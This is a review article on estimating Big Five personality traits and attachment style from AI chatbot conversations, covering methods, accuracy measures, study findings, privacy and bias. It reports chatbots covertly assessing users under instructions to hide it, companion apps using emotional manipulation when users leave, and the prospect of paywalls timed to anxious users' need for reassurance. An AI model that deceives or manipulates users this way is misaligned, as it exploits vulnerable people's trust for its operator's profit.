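# Psychological profiling from conversations with AI: misuse, privacy, synthetic data and bias

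## What psychological profiling from conversations is and how its accuracy is measured

Psychological profiling from conversations is the estimation of a person's lasting traits or mental states from what they type or say, increasingly to an AI chatbot. For example, *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message from a young adult participant's ChatGPT history: "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it". A system might estimate from this message that the writer scores high on attachment anxiety, a lasting fear of abandonment that goes with a strong need for reassurance. That estimate would have been right, since the participant's questionnaire answers fell in the top quarter of the sample for attachment anxiety.

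One message is weak evidence, though. Participants in the same top quarter also asked for a workout plan and a list of foods that people dislike, and about three quarters of their sampled messages concerned homework, technical problems or factual questions. A usable profile therefore draws on many messages or a long interview and relies on patterns the writer may never have noticed. Earlier software built profiles from Facebook likes in a similar way, a method the Cambridge Analytica scandal made notorious.

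### Personality, attachment and the instruments that measure them

Profiling usually targets the Big Five, the most widely accepted description of personality in psychology. The five traits are openness (imagination, interest in art and ideas), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (trust, altruism) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood, which some researchers score in reverse as emotional stability). A person's profile consists of their scores on all five. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* that the traits predict work performance and vulnerability to depression and anxiety, which explains why a clinician or an employer might want the scores.

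Psychologists mostly measure the Big Five with self-report questionnaires, in which people rate statements about themselves. One of the shortest, the BFI-10, has two statements per trait and takes about a minute (Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*). Someone who gives 4 out of 5 to "is outgoing, sociable" and 2 to "is reserved" scores 4 for extraversion, because the 2 is reversed to a 4 before the two ratings are averaged.

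Attachment theory began with infants, whose crying and clinging the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby saw as behavior that keeps them close to their caregivers. In the 1980s, psychologists extended the idea to adult couples. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, most researchers now place adults on two dimensions: attachment anxiety, which is worry about whether a partner is available and attentive, and attachment avoidance, which is a preference for not relying on others or opening up to them. A secure person scores low on both.

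Wang and colleagues used the ECR-SF, a questionnaire with six statements for each dimension, which people rate from 1 to 7. "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner" counts towards anxiety, and "I try to avoid getting too close to my partner" counts towards avoidance. Researchers get labels such as "anxious" or "secure" only by choosing cutoffs on these scales, and the choice greatly affects how many people get each label. When the psychologists Hazan and Shaver asked adults in 1987 to choose between three short self-descriptions, about 60% chose the secure one. Wang and colleagues divided their participants at the median of each scale, which classed only 27% as secure.

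In the Adult Attachment Interview, an interviewer asks a person about childhood and parents for about an hour, and trained coders then study the transcript. They focus less on what happened than on how coherently the person talks about it. Coders classify speakers who idealize their childhood or "forget" bad experiences as dismissing, and those who get caught up in old grievances as preoccupied. Secure speakers can describe even a hard childhood in a balanced way. Some coders also use a fourth class, unresolved, for people whose speech becomes confused when they discuss a loss or trauma.

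All of this takes a lot of labor. Stony Brook Attachment Research Lab's *The Adult Attachment Interview* describes a two-week course for coders, followed by 18 months of certification tests. In *Celebrating more than 26,000 adult attachment interviews*, Bakermans-Kranenburg, Dagan and colleagues estimate that those interviews took 170 years of one person's work, or roughly a day and a half each. Software that could do the coding in seconds would therefore be appealing. Certified coders also disagree on some interviews. For the couples study *Securely stressed*, two of them independently coded 15 interviews and reached a kappa of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

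A profiling system would also have to be clear about which instrument it imitates. The interview and the questionnaires use similar terms, but a meta-analysis in *The Adult Attachment Interview and self-reports of attachment style* (2007), with 961 participants, found an average correlation of 0.09 between them, close to zero. One reason may be that people's attachment affects how they answer. Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues cite evidence that dismissing people describe their relationships too favorably, while preoccupied people may exaggerate their worries. Two profiling systems, one built on interviews and the other on the ECR-SF, could therefore disagree about the same person even if each copied its instrument perfectly.

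### Three ways of turning text into a score

Counting words is the oldest of the three methods. The standard program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which has over 100 built-in dictionaries for categories such as emotion, social ties or first-person pronouns. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program compares every word of a text with each dictionary and reports the percentage of words that match each one. In the message about the ex, three of eleven words ("i", "my", "i") are first-person singular pronouns, so that category gets 27%. Researchers then check whether people with higher percentages also have higher trait scores.

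The words people use are weakly related to their personality traits. In *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, Koutsoumpis et al. (2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people and found that the strongest correlations between a word category and a Big Five trait were only 0.08 to 0.14. The correlations were mostly stronger in longer texts.

A classifier learns from examples. Developers collect texts from people who have also filled in a questionnaire or sat for a coded interview, and a program searches for the combination of text features that best reproduces the known scores or classes. The features are now often embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. In *Chatting Up Attachment*, Soares, McCurdy and colleagues (2024) converted each interview answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, averaged these over the interview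 and gave the result to simple classifiers. Developers can also fine-tune a language model, which means adjusting the model itself using labelled examples of the same kind.

Zero-shot prompting, in which a user instructs a language model to judge a text, removes that requirement, so anyone who has a chatbot and a person's messages can do it. A prompt printed in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* begins "You are an expert psychologist specializing in personality analysis", lists the components of each trait and includes an instruction to assign scores from 1 to 5.

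The best method depends on the material. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to the same 518 interviews. For conscientiousness, GPT-5 mini with a zero-shot prompt reached a correlation of 0.16 with the questionnaire, the best embeddings reached 0.57, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.69 and 0.72 in two training runs. For openness, the fine-tuned model failed, with correlations slightly below zero.

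Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, found a different ranking of the methods using short spoken answers from 374 people at workplace training sessions. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.08 for word counts, 0.12 for embeddings, and 0.17 and 0.20 for direct scoring by two language models. Both models were newer than GPT-5 mini, and one was GPT-5.4, but the task also differed, so comparing the two studies does not show how much of the gain is due to the model.

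### Reliability, validity and the measures of accuracy

A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. Language models can be highly reliable but have poor validity. Zhu, Jin and Coifman ran GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, three times on the same interviews. Its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly across runs (1.00 on an index with a maximum of 1), but their correlation with people's own questionnaire scores was at most 0.21. A user who repeats a prompt and gets the same profile has therefore not confirmed that the profile is accurate.

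Short questionnaires are less reliable than long ones. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues checked how well the two BFI-10 statements for each trait agreed with each other. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, where 1 would be full consistency. Under the standard formula of test theory, the correlation between any prediction and a noisy score cannot be expected to exceed the square root of that score's reliability. For openness, this gives a ceiling of about 0.65 even for a flawless system, so some of the failure to predict openness comes from the questionnaire itself. Questionnaires also record how people see themselves, so a system that closely matches their scores is predicting self-descriptions, which is not quite the same as measuring personality.

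Correlation, written r, is the most common measure of validity for scores on a scale. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues treat values under 0.3 as weak, 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate and above 0.5 as stronger evidence. If the system's scores and the scores it is checked against both follow a bell curve, a person whom the system places in the upper half is actually there 60% of the time at r = 0.3, 67% at r = 0.5 and 75% at r = 0.7, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 between attachment anxiety and several features of people's messages, so they describe their result as one about groups, not a way of diagnosing individuals.

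Correlation also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low, because it measures only whether people with higher predictions tend to have higher true scores. In Yang and Li's data, the 38 people who described themselves as distinctly disagreeable had an average self-reported agreeableness of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, but one of the language models gave them an average of 6.7. Both models gave people with unusual scores estimates closer to a socially acceptable middle, and for four of the five traits their estimates were less accurate than assigning everyone the average score.

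When a system sorts people into classes, other measures apply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have high attachment anxiety, and a system flags 240 users, 120 of them correctly.

- Recall is the share of the group that the system finds: 120 of 200, or 0.60.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who belong in the group: 120 of 240, or 0.50.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or 0.55.
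- AUC describes the ranking before anyone chooses a cut-off: at 0.80, a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member in 80 of 100 pairs, and 0.50 is guessing.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be very misleading here. The system in the example is right about 800 of the 1,000 users, but a program that never flags anyone would be right about just as many.

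### What people state and what a system infers

The person who wrote about missing an ex stated two facts, a breakup and bad sleep. High attachment anxiety is inferred data, which the writer never mentioned and may not know about. The distinction between stated and inferred data matters for legal definitions of personal data. It also matters in practice, because the usual privacy tools look for things people state, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Wang and colleagues argue that how people write can also reveal sensitive information. Deleting a name from a message leaves its pronouns and emotional tone unchanged. People also can't easily correct an inference they haven't been shown, and given the figures above, many inferences will be wrong.

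### Uses, and the people who can be harmed

There are good reasons to build such systems. Only about half of psychologists report routinely using standardized assessments, according to *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, and questionnaires depend on how well people know themselves. An estimate based on a patient's own account could therefore add useful information. Soares and colleagues give the example of a therapist who learns that a patient has an avoidant style and can expect difficulty establishing a close working relationship. Chatbots could also adapt to their users. Wang and colleagues suggest giving explanations and checkable sources to avoidant users, who tend to trust ChatGPT less. For anxious users, who trust it more, they suggest firmer boundaries and encouragement to turn to other people.

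The same estimate can also be used to exploit the user. Wang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that puts up a paywall when it detects that a user needs reassurance. Anyone a finished system profiles is exposed to this kind of misuse, even if they had no part in building it. Profiling raises three questions, and one is how others could exploit people's profiles and how well that would work.

Profiling also raises privacy concerns for the people whose conversations train the system. The interviews that Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used came from firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and people recruited after injuries or traumatic events, among others, and some had talked about the most frightening moments of their work. They had consented to research, and the researchers removed identifying details. Developers who want to avoid handling such material can use synthetic data instead.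 Soares and colleagues, for example, had language models play adults with invented childhoods and trained classifiers on the resulting interviews. It is unclear whether this removes the privacy problem or only moves it elsewhere.

A system can also be systematically wrong about particular groups. Of the 518 people in the interview data, 402 were White, and a model trained mostly on one population may wrongly associate another population's way of speaking with a trait. Average figures can hide these errors. A recall of 0.60 could be 0.75 for one half of the group and 0.45 for the other, and only calculating recall separately for each half would reveal the difference.

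## What ordinary ChatGPT histories reveal about personality and attachment

Interviews about a person's life are useful for profiling because the interviewer asks about what a psychologist wants to know, whereas a ChatGPT history contains whatever the user needed, such as essay corrections, code, recipes and occasionally a confession. Users can export this history as a file with every message, every answer and the time of each, and researchers have begun asking volunteers to donate these logs. In 2026, a group at ETH Zurich searched donated logs for signs of the Big Five traits, and Wang's group at the University of Washington searched them for attachment anxiety and avoidance.

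### Personality traits in 62,090 chats

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats (about 93 per person) from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom. The users also took a standard personality test. For each trait, the researchers sorted people into three levels, in effect low, medium and high, and tried to predict each person's level from their chats.

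To make the predictions, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards and is not a chatbot. It converts a text into numbers, and a final layer uses them to pick one of the three levels.

Plain accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline here. If the three levels are equally common, guessing is right 33% of the time, but if 55% of participants score at the medium level for some trait, answering "medium" for everyone is right 55% of the time.

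Cögendez and colleagues report that their models did better than chance in "multiple cases", but they don't claim this for every trait and every kind of chat. Their main example is extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This gain is relative, so a baseline of 33% would rise to 48%, and the classifier would still put about half of the users at the wrong level.

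Desmarais reports in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the highest accuracy was 61%. The model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability best, according to Desmarais, and struggled with conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the best predicted. Neuroticism is the reverse of emotional stability, so the two accounts agree on that trait and differ on the other. They may differ because one ranks traits by accuracy and the other by relative gain over the baseline. A trait with a baseline of 55% and an accuracy of 61% would come out ahead on accuracy, but its relative gain would be only 11%, compared with 44% for extraversion.

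The topic of a chat also mattered. RBC-Ukraine reports that conversations about relationships helped the model estimate extraversion, and conversations about religion helped with conscientiousness. It is a little surprising that the model struggled with conscientiousness in other chats, since a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini predicted this trait very well from the interviews that Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used. But both the models and the material were very different. People who talk about their lives for an hour will probably mention whether they finish what they start, which is unlikely to come up when someone asks for a pasta recipe.

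Accuracy rose with the length of the history. One gloomy message may reflect only a bad day, but the effects of single days largely cancel out over several months. The people who use ChatGPT most are therefore the easiest to profile, and the company that stores their complete histories can profile them more accurately than someone who obtains a few chats.

A stronger model might get more out of the same logs. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial language models score the Big Five without training examples, and the scores converged with self-reports. But their participants had recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries, which are much more personal than most chatbot requests. Yang and Li got weak results with GPT-5.4 on short workplace answers, which is a reason not to expect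 too much from a newer model alone.

According to Desmarais, the Zurich researchers consider the risk to any one user quite small but see "major risks at large scale", such as disinformation and political propaganda. This makes sense because a campaign that sends millions of messages can misjudge many people and still benefit, provided that it matches messages to readers more often than chance would and that matched messages are more persuasive.

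### Attachment anxiety and the experience of using ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues recruited 510 young adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All said they had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. Of these, 168 completed both the attachment questionnaire and a second one about their experiences with ChatGPT. After the researchers dropped logs that were shorter than ten pages or mostly in other languages, 105 logs remained, each covering between three months and three years.

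The second questionnaire asked people to rate 11 statements from 1 to 5. Some were about emotional engagement, such as feeling emotionally understood when using ChatGPT. Others were about trusting its information, worrying about relying on it too heavily, feeling more capable with its help, and changes in how people write, learn and communicate. The table shows how the ratings were linked to both attachment dimensions after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and how often people used ChatGPT.

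| Experience with ChatGPT | Link with attachment anxiety | Link with attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | 0.43 | 0.01 (could be zero) |
| Trust in its information | 0.27 | -0.15 |
| Feeling more capable | 0.13 | -0.17 |
| Changed behavior | 0.19 | 0.03 (could be zero) |
| Worry about relying on it | 0.18 (could be zero) | 0.02 (could be zero) |

A value of 0.27 means that if two otherwise similar users differ by one standard deviation in attachment anxiety, the more anxious one is likely to score 0.27 standard deviations higher on trust. The link with emotional engagement is clearly the strongest, with an unadjusted correlation of 0.40. About 39% of all participants agreed that they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and this preference was also more common among those with high attachment anxiety (r = 0.44).

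Most of the answers in the logs came from GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o's personality, so people may engage differently with OpenAI's later models. But a link between attachment anxiety and heavy emotional use also appears in other populations. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults about addictive chatbot use that interferes with daily life.

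### Emotion words, "I" words and a null result

To find out whether attachment also affects how people write, Wang and colleagues ran the word-counting program LIWC on the logs. They used only the 19,930 messages with fewer than 20 words, because longer ones often contained pasted homework or code. They averaged each person's results so that someone who had written thousands of messages would count no more than anyone else.

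The researchers compared 82 language measures with each attachment dimension. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of the 82 would seem to be linked to attachment anxiety by chance, so they applied a statistical correction that limits the share of false positives. After the correction, people with higher attachment anxiety still used more affect words, meaning words for feelings and judgments such as "love" or "hurt" (r = 0.31), more "I" words (r = 0.28) and more language about the future (r = 0.28). They used more of both positive and negative affect words.

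A correlation of 0.31 means that affect words and attachment anxiety share about 10% of their variance (0.31² = 0.096). The rest reflects other factors, including errors in both measures. Predicting each user's anxiety from their affect words would make the typical error only about 5% smaller than assuming that every user was average. The correlation is also uncertain because the sample was only 105 people. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, which corresponds to a shared variance of 2% to 22%.

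A weak correlation across many users reveals very little about any one of them. For example, a company might flag the quarter of its users who use the most affect words. If affect-word use and anxiety both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.31, about 39% of the flagged users would be in the most anxious quarter, compared with 25% by chance. The flag would be better than chance but still wrong about six times out of ten. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but expect that better systems will eventually be able to detect attachment patterns in individuals.

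Attachment avoidance did not correlate reliably with any of the word counts. Its strongest correlation, with pronouns such as "they", was 0.21 and was not significant after the correction. Avoidant users did not write more or fewer messages than others either. This may be because avoidance mostly affects what people hold back, which word counts can't measure. The sample was also too small to detect weak links, and LIWC ignores context, so a language model might still find something. For now, a company could identify avoidant users better by asking whether they trust the chatbot than by counting their words.

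The researchers also read ten messages from each of ten highly anxious and ten highly avoidant users, leaving out people who scored high on both dimensions. Homework, technical help and information requests made up 74% of the anxious group's messages and 88% of the avoidant group's. Messages in which users expressed themselves made up 13% and 7%, respectively, and their content also differed. One anxious user wrote "Can you please love me?", while the avoidant users' examples include a request to be drawn as a cartoon character. With only ten people in each group, however, one or two unusually open users could have produced the gap.

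Wang and colleagues conclude that even transactional conversations can reveal a user's attachment style, since they found the word patterns in logs made up mostly of such requests. But they averaged the word counts over all of a person's short messages, so the whole link could come from the personal ones. A user who occasionally asks ChatGPT for love will use more affect words and more "I" words than one who never does, even if their homework questions are identical. Settling this would require counting the words in the transactional messages alone. The 20-word limit is a further complication because it excludes long messages about a breakup as well as pasted essays.

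If only personal messages were revealing, users could avoid being profiled by keeping personal topics out of the chatbot. Wang and colleagues believe revealing patterns run through every request, in which case neither this precaution nor deleting sensitive passages afterwards would work.

### A paywall at a moment of need

Wang and colleagues combine the questionnaire and log results to argue that a chatbot's owner could exploit anxiously attached users. These users are more engaged, trust ChatGPT more, and change their behavior because of it more often, yet they don't report more worry about depending on it. If the chatbot can also recognize them, its owner could time a message limit or a paywall to the moment when they most want reassurance. The researchers did not observe ChatGPT doing this, but they consider it realistic because other companies have used similar tactics, such as playing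 on people's self-consciousness to sell beauty products or on their fears to sell surveillance products.

Some of these steps are weaker than others. The statement about trust concerned the accuracy of ChatGPT's information, and the ones about behavior concerned writing, learning and professional communication. Someone who accepts a chatbot's edits to an essay won't necessarily accept its offer of a subscription. The finding about worry depends on a single statement about relying too heavily on ChatGPT "for tasks", which leaves out emotional reliance. The estimated link with anxiety was 0.18, with an interval from about -0.02 to 0.38, which is too wide to establish a link or rule one out.

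The commercial step has better support, mostly from companion apps, which offer a virtual friend or partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) explains that these apps typically earn money from engagement. It cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used "emotional manipulation tactics" when users tried to leave. The paper suggests that people want to look after a chatbot that seems distressed, and predicts that this will keep users with stronger attachments on the app for longer. That prediction still needs to be tested in an experiment.

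Users can also suffer when a company restricts a companion they already have. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites research in which some people reported "genuine grief" after companies removed a chatbot's affectionate behavior or put it behind a paywall. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper about teenagers and companion chatbots, describes how users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company then restored access to the old model, but only for paying users. Switching to a competitor is not an easy solution either. One user thought that the same character on another service would no longer feel like the same companion.

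None of these companies needed a psychological profile. If the prediction about attachment is right, a chatbot that pleads with every departing user will affect the anxious ones most, even if the company doesn't know who they are. And when a user writes "Can you please love me?", the need for reassurance is obvious from the message.

A profile would let a company show the pressure only to the people most likely to give in, without annoying the rest. A journalist or regulator who tested the chatbot with a new account might never see it. Weak predictions would be good enough for this. Among a million users, the 250,000 with the most affect words would include about 96,000 of the most anxious quarter, compared with 62,500 in a random selection of the same size. The company would reach about 50% more of these anxious users with the same number of paywalls, and would lose very little by showing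 some paywalls to the wrong people.

### Protecting anxious users without profiling them

Wang and colleagues want designers to treat anxiously attached people, about a fifth of adults by their estimate, as a vulnerable group. They also want regulators to consider banning the use of psychological profiles for commercial purposes, such as increasing engagement or pressing users to buy, or at least to make companies disclose it. These aims can conflict, because a chatbot can give anxious users special treatment only if it knows who they are, and the obvious way to find out is to profile everyone.

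Such profiling would also be a poor way to protect anxious users. In the example above, flagging a quarter of the users finds only about 39% of the most anxious quarter. For an exploiter, the missed users are only lost sales. A protective system would leave them without help they needed, and most of the users it flagged would get firmer boundaries for no reason. Exploitation becomes worthwhile at a much lower accuracy than protection does, so there is likely to be a period in which profiling is accurate enough to harm anxious users but not to help them.

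Most of the measures that Wang and colleagues suggest would work without a profile. The firmer boundaries would begin when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional matters, which the chatbot can detect from the conversation itself. It could then acknowledge the user's feelings, encourage contact with other people, or offer a short grounding exercise. It could also answer honestly instead of agreeing with everything, which would be good for all users. If the company applied these measures to everyone, they would reach the anxious users that a classifier misses, and the company would have no list of vulnerable people to misuse or leak.

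But many people would get advice they don't need. A secure person who complains about a colleague while asking for help with an email might find it patronizing to be told to call a friend. Designers could reduce this problem by having the chatbot react only to strong signals, but it would then miss weaker ones.

A system can also look for signs of dependence without assessing the user's personality. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies such risks in conversations with AI companions and studies how to detect them. In one case, a woman who feared losing her boyfriend got advice from a chatbot and then wrote that she was sad to be talking to an AI because she had no one else to turn to. A system can respond to this statement about her situation without concluding that she is an anxious person, and it can delete the statement once the conversation is over. But if the company stores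 every such alert under her name, it will soon have a profile of her, even if it calls it something less alarming.

A law could also allow profiling for protection and forbid it for profit. Wang and colleagues' proposal leads roughly there, since it targets commercial uses. But the same estimate serves both purposes, and the difference may lie mainly in how a company describes it. Giving an anxious user extra warmth can be presented as supportive, but it may also keep the user subscribed. Outsiders would have to examine what the chatbot does differently for such users and whether they end up spending more time and money on it.

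Measures meant to protect users can also upset them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes users of companion chatbots becoming distressed when an answer did not match what they had come to expect. If a chatbot suddenly becomes more reserved, it could confirm the fears of someone who mainly fears abandonment. This is probably why Wang and colleagues recommend that chatbots continue to validate people's feelings while pointing them towards other people, and that designers consult therapists who work with attachment. They have not tested whether this works. An experiment would have to follow anxious users for several months, since a boundary that upsets them at first may still help them over time.

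Companies could also ask users directly. The attachment questionnaire is short, and a user who wants firmer boundaries could fill it in or switch them on in the settings. This would be more accurate than guessing from affect words, and the user would know about it. For companies that profile people anyway, Wang and colleagues propose a page where users can see how the system has classified them and correct it. But a voluntary setting helps only those who see a reason to use it. If anxiously attached people are no more worried about depending on ChatGPT than anyone else, many of those who need the setting most will leave it off.

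## Testing language models' personality judgements against questionnaires

A chatbot's personality profile usually sounds competent, whether or not it is right. A group at Kent State University in Ohio compared such profiles, based on spoken interviews, with the participants' own questionnaire answers. Zhu, Jin and Coifman first tested GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model from Meta and a DeepSeek model. Zhu, Li and colleagues then added GPT-5 mini in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (2025).

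### The Kent State interviews

Interviewers talked to 555 American adults, many of whom were coping with a stressful job, an illness or an injury. They first asked what each person had done the day before, then asked about difficult and happy experiences. Participants filled in the BFI-10 in the same session, and 518 gave complete answers.

The researchers asked the models to rate each participant from 1 to 5 on the ten statements and on the five traits. They tried two prompts for the traits. The zero-shot prompt asked for the scores directly. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to list cues in the person's language, consider what they implied and then give a score.

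Neither prompt worked well. The highest correlation with the questionnaire was 0.27, for the statement "tends to be lazy". For a whole trait, the highest was 0.25, from GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness with the zero-shot prompt. All models had negative correlations on "is outgoing, sociable", so people who called themselves outgoing tended to get slightly lower ratings than people who did not. When the researchers sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high, the models chose the right level for 23% to 49% of people. Cohen's kappa was about 0.1 or below, barely better than chance.

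The models were usually no more than one level off, and Llama with the step-by-step prompt managed this for everyone on three traits. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because a program that always answers "moderate" can never be more than one level off, and Llama's answers clustered around "moderate".

The scores were very repeatable. When 50 participants were scored three times, agreement between runs was at least 0.81 on every trait. Different models also agreed fairly well with each other when they used the zero-shot prompt. They agreed most on neuroticism, at 0.76, although none of the three models compared had a correlation above 0.15 with people's own neuroticism scores. The models apparently rely on similar cues to judge neuroticism, but those cues don't match how people describe themselves.

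More text helped only up to a point. With the first 100 words of an interview, most of GPT-4.1 mini's correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they peaked at 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000 words, gave lower correlations and larger errors on several traits. The ETH Zurich study did find that longer ChatGPT histories make profiles more accurate, but those histories covered many separate occasions, while a longer interview mostly adds detail about the same few events.

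Zhu and colleagues describe a participant whose week had been full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model treated the busy week as evidence of a lasting trait and rated the person's extraversion at 4.5, while the person's own score was 2.0. It also gave a high score for conscientiousness because the participant mentioned finished assignments, and it ignored remarks about waking up late and feeling disorganized.

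The way the researchers prepared the transcripts may have made the results worse. For the version with four models, they removed punctuation and a standard list of common English words, including "I" and "not", so "I am not organized" would become "organized". But this can't be the main reason the results were weak. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues later gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews as ordinary conversations, with the interviewers' questions left in, and its best correlation was still only 0.16.

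### Scores that drift towards a pleasant average

The models gave too many people moderate or high scores. According to the questionnaires, roughly 100 participants were highly agreeable or highly conscientious, but the models put nearly 300 more in the top level for these traits.

Earlier tests found a similar positivity bias. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reviews one in which GPT-3 tended to rate Facebook users as open and emotionally stable, and another in which GPT-4 often rated Czech writers "high" on a trait but rarely "low". In the paper's own experiments, five models judged whether a trait was present in a text, and adding detailed descriptions of the trait to the prompt made them more likely to answer "present". Overall accuracy did not reveal this, so the researchers recommend reporting recall separately for people with and without the trait.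 For example, a model that calls almost everyone agreeable will have high recall for agreeable people but very low recall for disagreeable ones.

Models can also underestimate people. In the chatbot experiment in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), GPT-4 mostly gave participants lower scores than they had given themselves. Both errors could occur if a model gives nearly everyone a mildly favorable score, which would be too high for people who rate themselves low and too low for people who rate themselves very highly. The Kent State participants rated themselves unusually low, averaging 2.6 for agreeableness and 2.7 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5.

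Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested for this habit. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire as each person would. Then they repeated the test without the posts. For openness, the small model Gemma missed people's true scores by an average of 0.49 points with their posts and 0.47 points without them. Its apparently good result therefore came from guessing what a typical person would answer.

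GPT-4's average error was slightly lower with the posts (0.50) than without them (0.58). Its error was about 0.2 points for the quarter of users with the highest openness and 1.1 points for the quarter with the lowest. The average looked small because most of these Facebook users scored high on openness. The models did worst on people with unusual scores, who are often the ones a clinician or an advertiser wants to find.

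### Why some tests came out better

Peters and colleagues recruited 600 Americans in February 2024, of whom 566 remained in the final sample. Each participant exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, knowing that it was an AI but not what the study was about. Participants then filled in the 60-statement questionnaire, which is more reliable than the BFI-10.

The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions: be a helpful assistant, get to know the user, or rate the user's Big Five traits while keeping the conversation natural. The third instruction added, "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the questionnaire was 0.12 for the helpful assistant, 0.22 for the chatbot that got to know the user and 0.44 for the one that secretly assessed them.

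The model and the number of messages were the same each time, so the difference came from the questions the chatbot asked. The assistant was closest to ordinary ChatGPT use, and its profiles were the least accurate. But half of the participants could use the chatbot however they liked, and the secret assessor profiled them just as accurately (0.45) as those told to have a conversation (0.44). Participants also found the secret assessor about as natural and pleasant as the chatbot that was only getting to know them. A company could get a much better profile by having its chatbot ask a few friendly questions, and its users would probably not notice.

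Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, also used targeted questions. Their participants had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked, for example, about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. The correlations with a 50-statement questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 33 participants. For example, a measured correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64.

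Wright and colleagues' good results are harder to explain, since the researchers didn't ask targeted questions. Their more than 160 participants only recorded their thoughts or kept video diaries. The average of seven commercial models' scores matched participants' own answers better than any single model's scores did. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between models, but not errors they share.

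Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, analyzed video diaries from 108 people, who had talked for about a minute a day about the day's most important event. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the diaries for psychological problems such as anxious mood, withdrawal and impulsiveness. The average correlation with participants' own daily ratings was 0.42. Each person had recorded about 15 diaries of 120 words, or 1,800 words in total, well below the length of the average Kent State transcript. But the diaries covered about two weeks, so one unusual day had less effect than it would in a single interview.

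Part of this advantage comes from the timing of the self-ratings, which participants made on the same days they recorded the diaries. When Ringwald and colleagues instead compared the models' scores with a questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation was only 0.28. Their statistical method also removes some day-to-day noise, which makes their correlations higher than the simple correlations from Kent State.

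| Source | What the model had to go on | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview about recent experiences | At most 0.25 for any trait |
| Peters and colleagues | 15 messages to a plain assistant | 0.12 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | 15 messages to a chatbot getting to know the user | 0.22 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | 15 messages to a secretly assessing chatbot | 0.44 on average |
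| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 short guided chats | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 one-minute diaries | 0.42 on average, for psychological problems |

### Whether newer models are more accurate

So far, newer models have not clearly outperformed older ones. On the Kent State interviews, GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini. Yang and Li's test of GPT-5.4 on short workplace answers also gave weak correlations.

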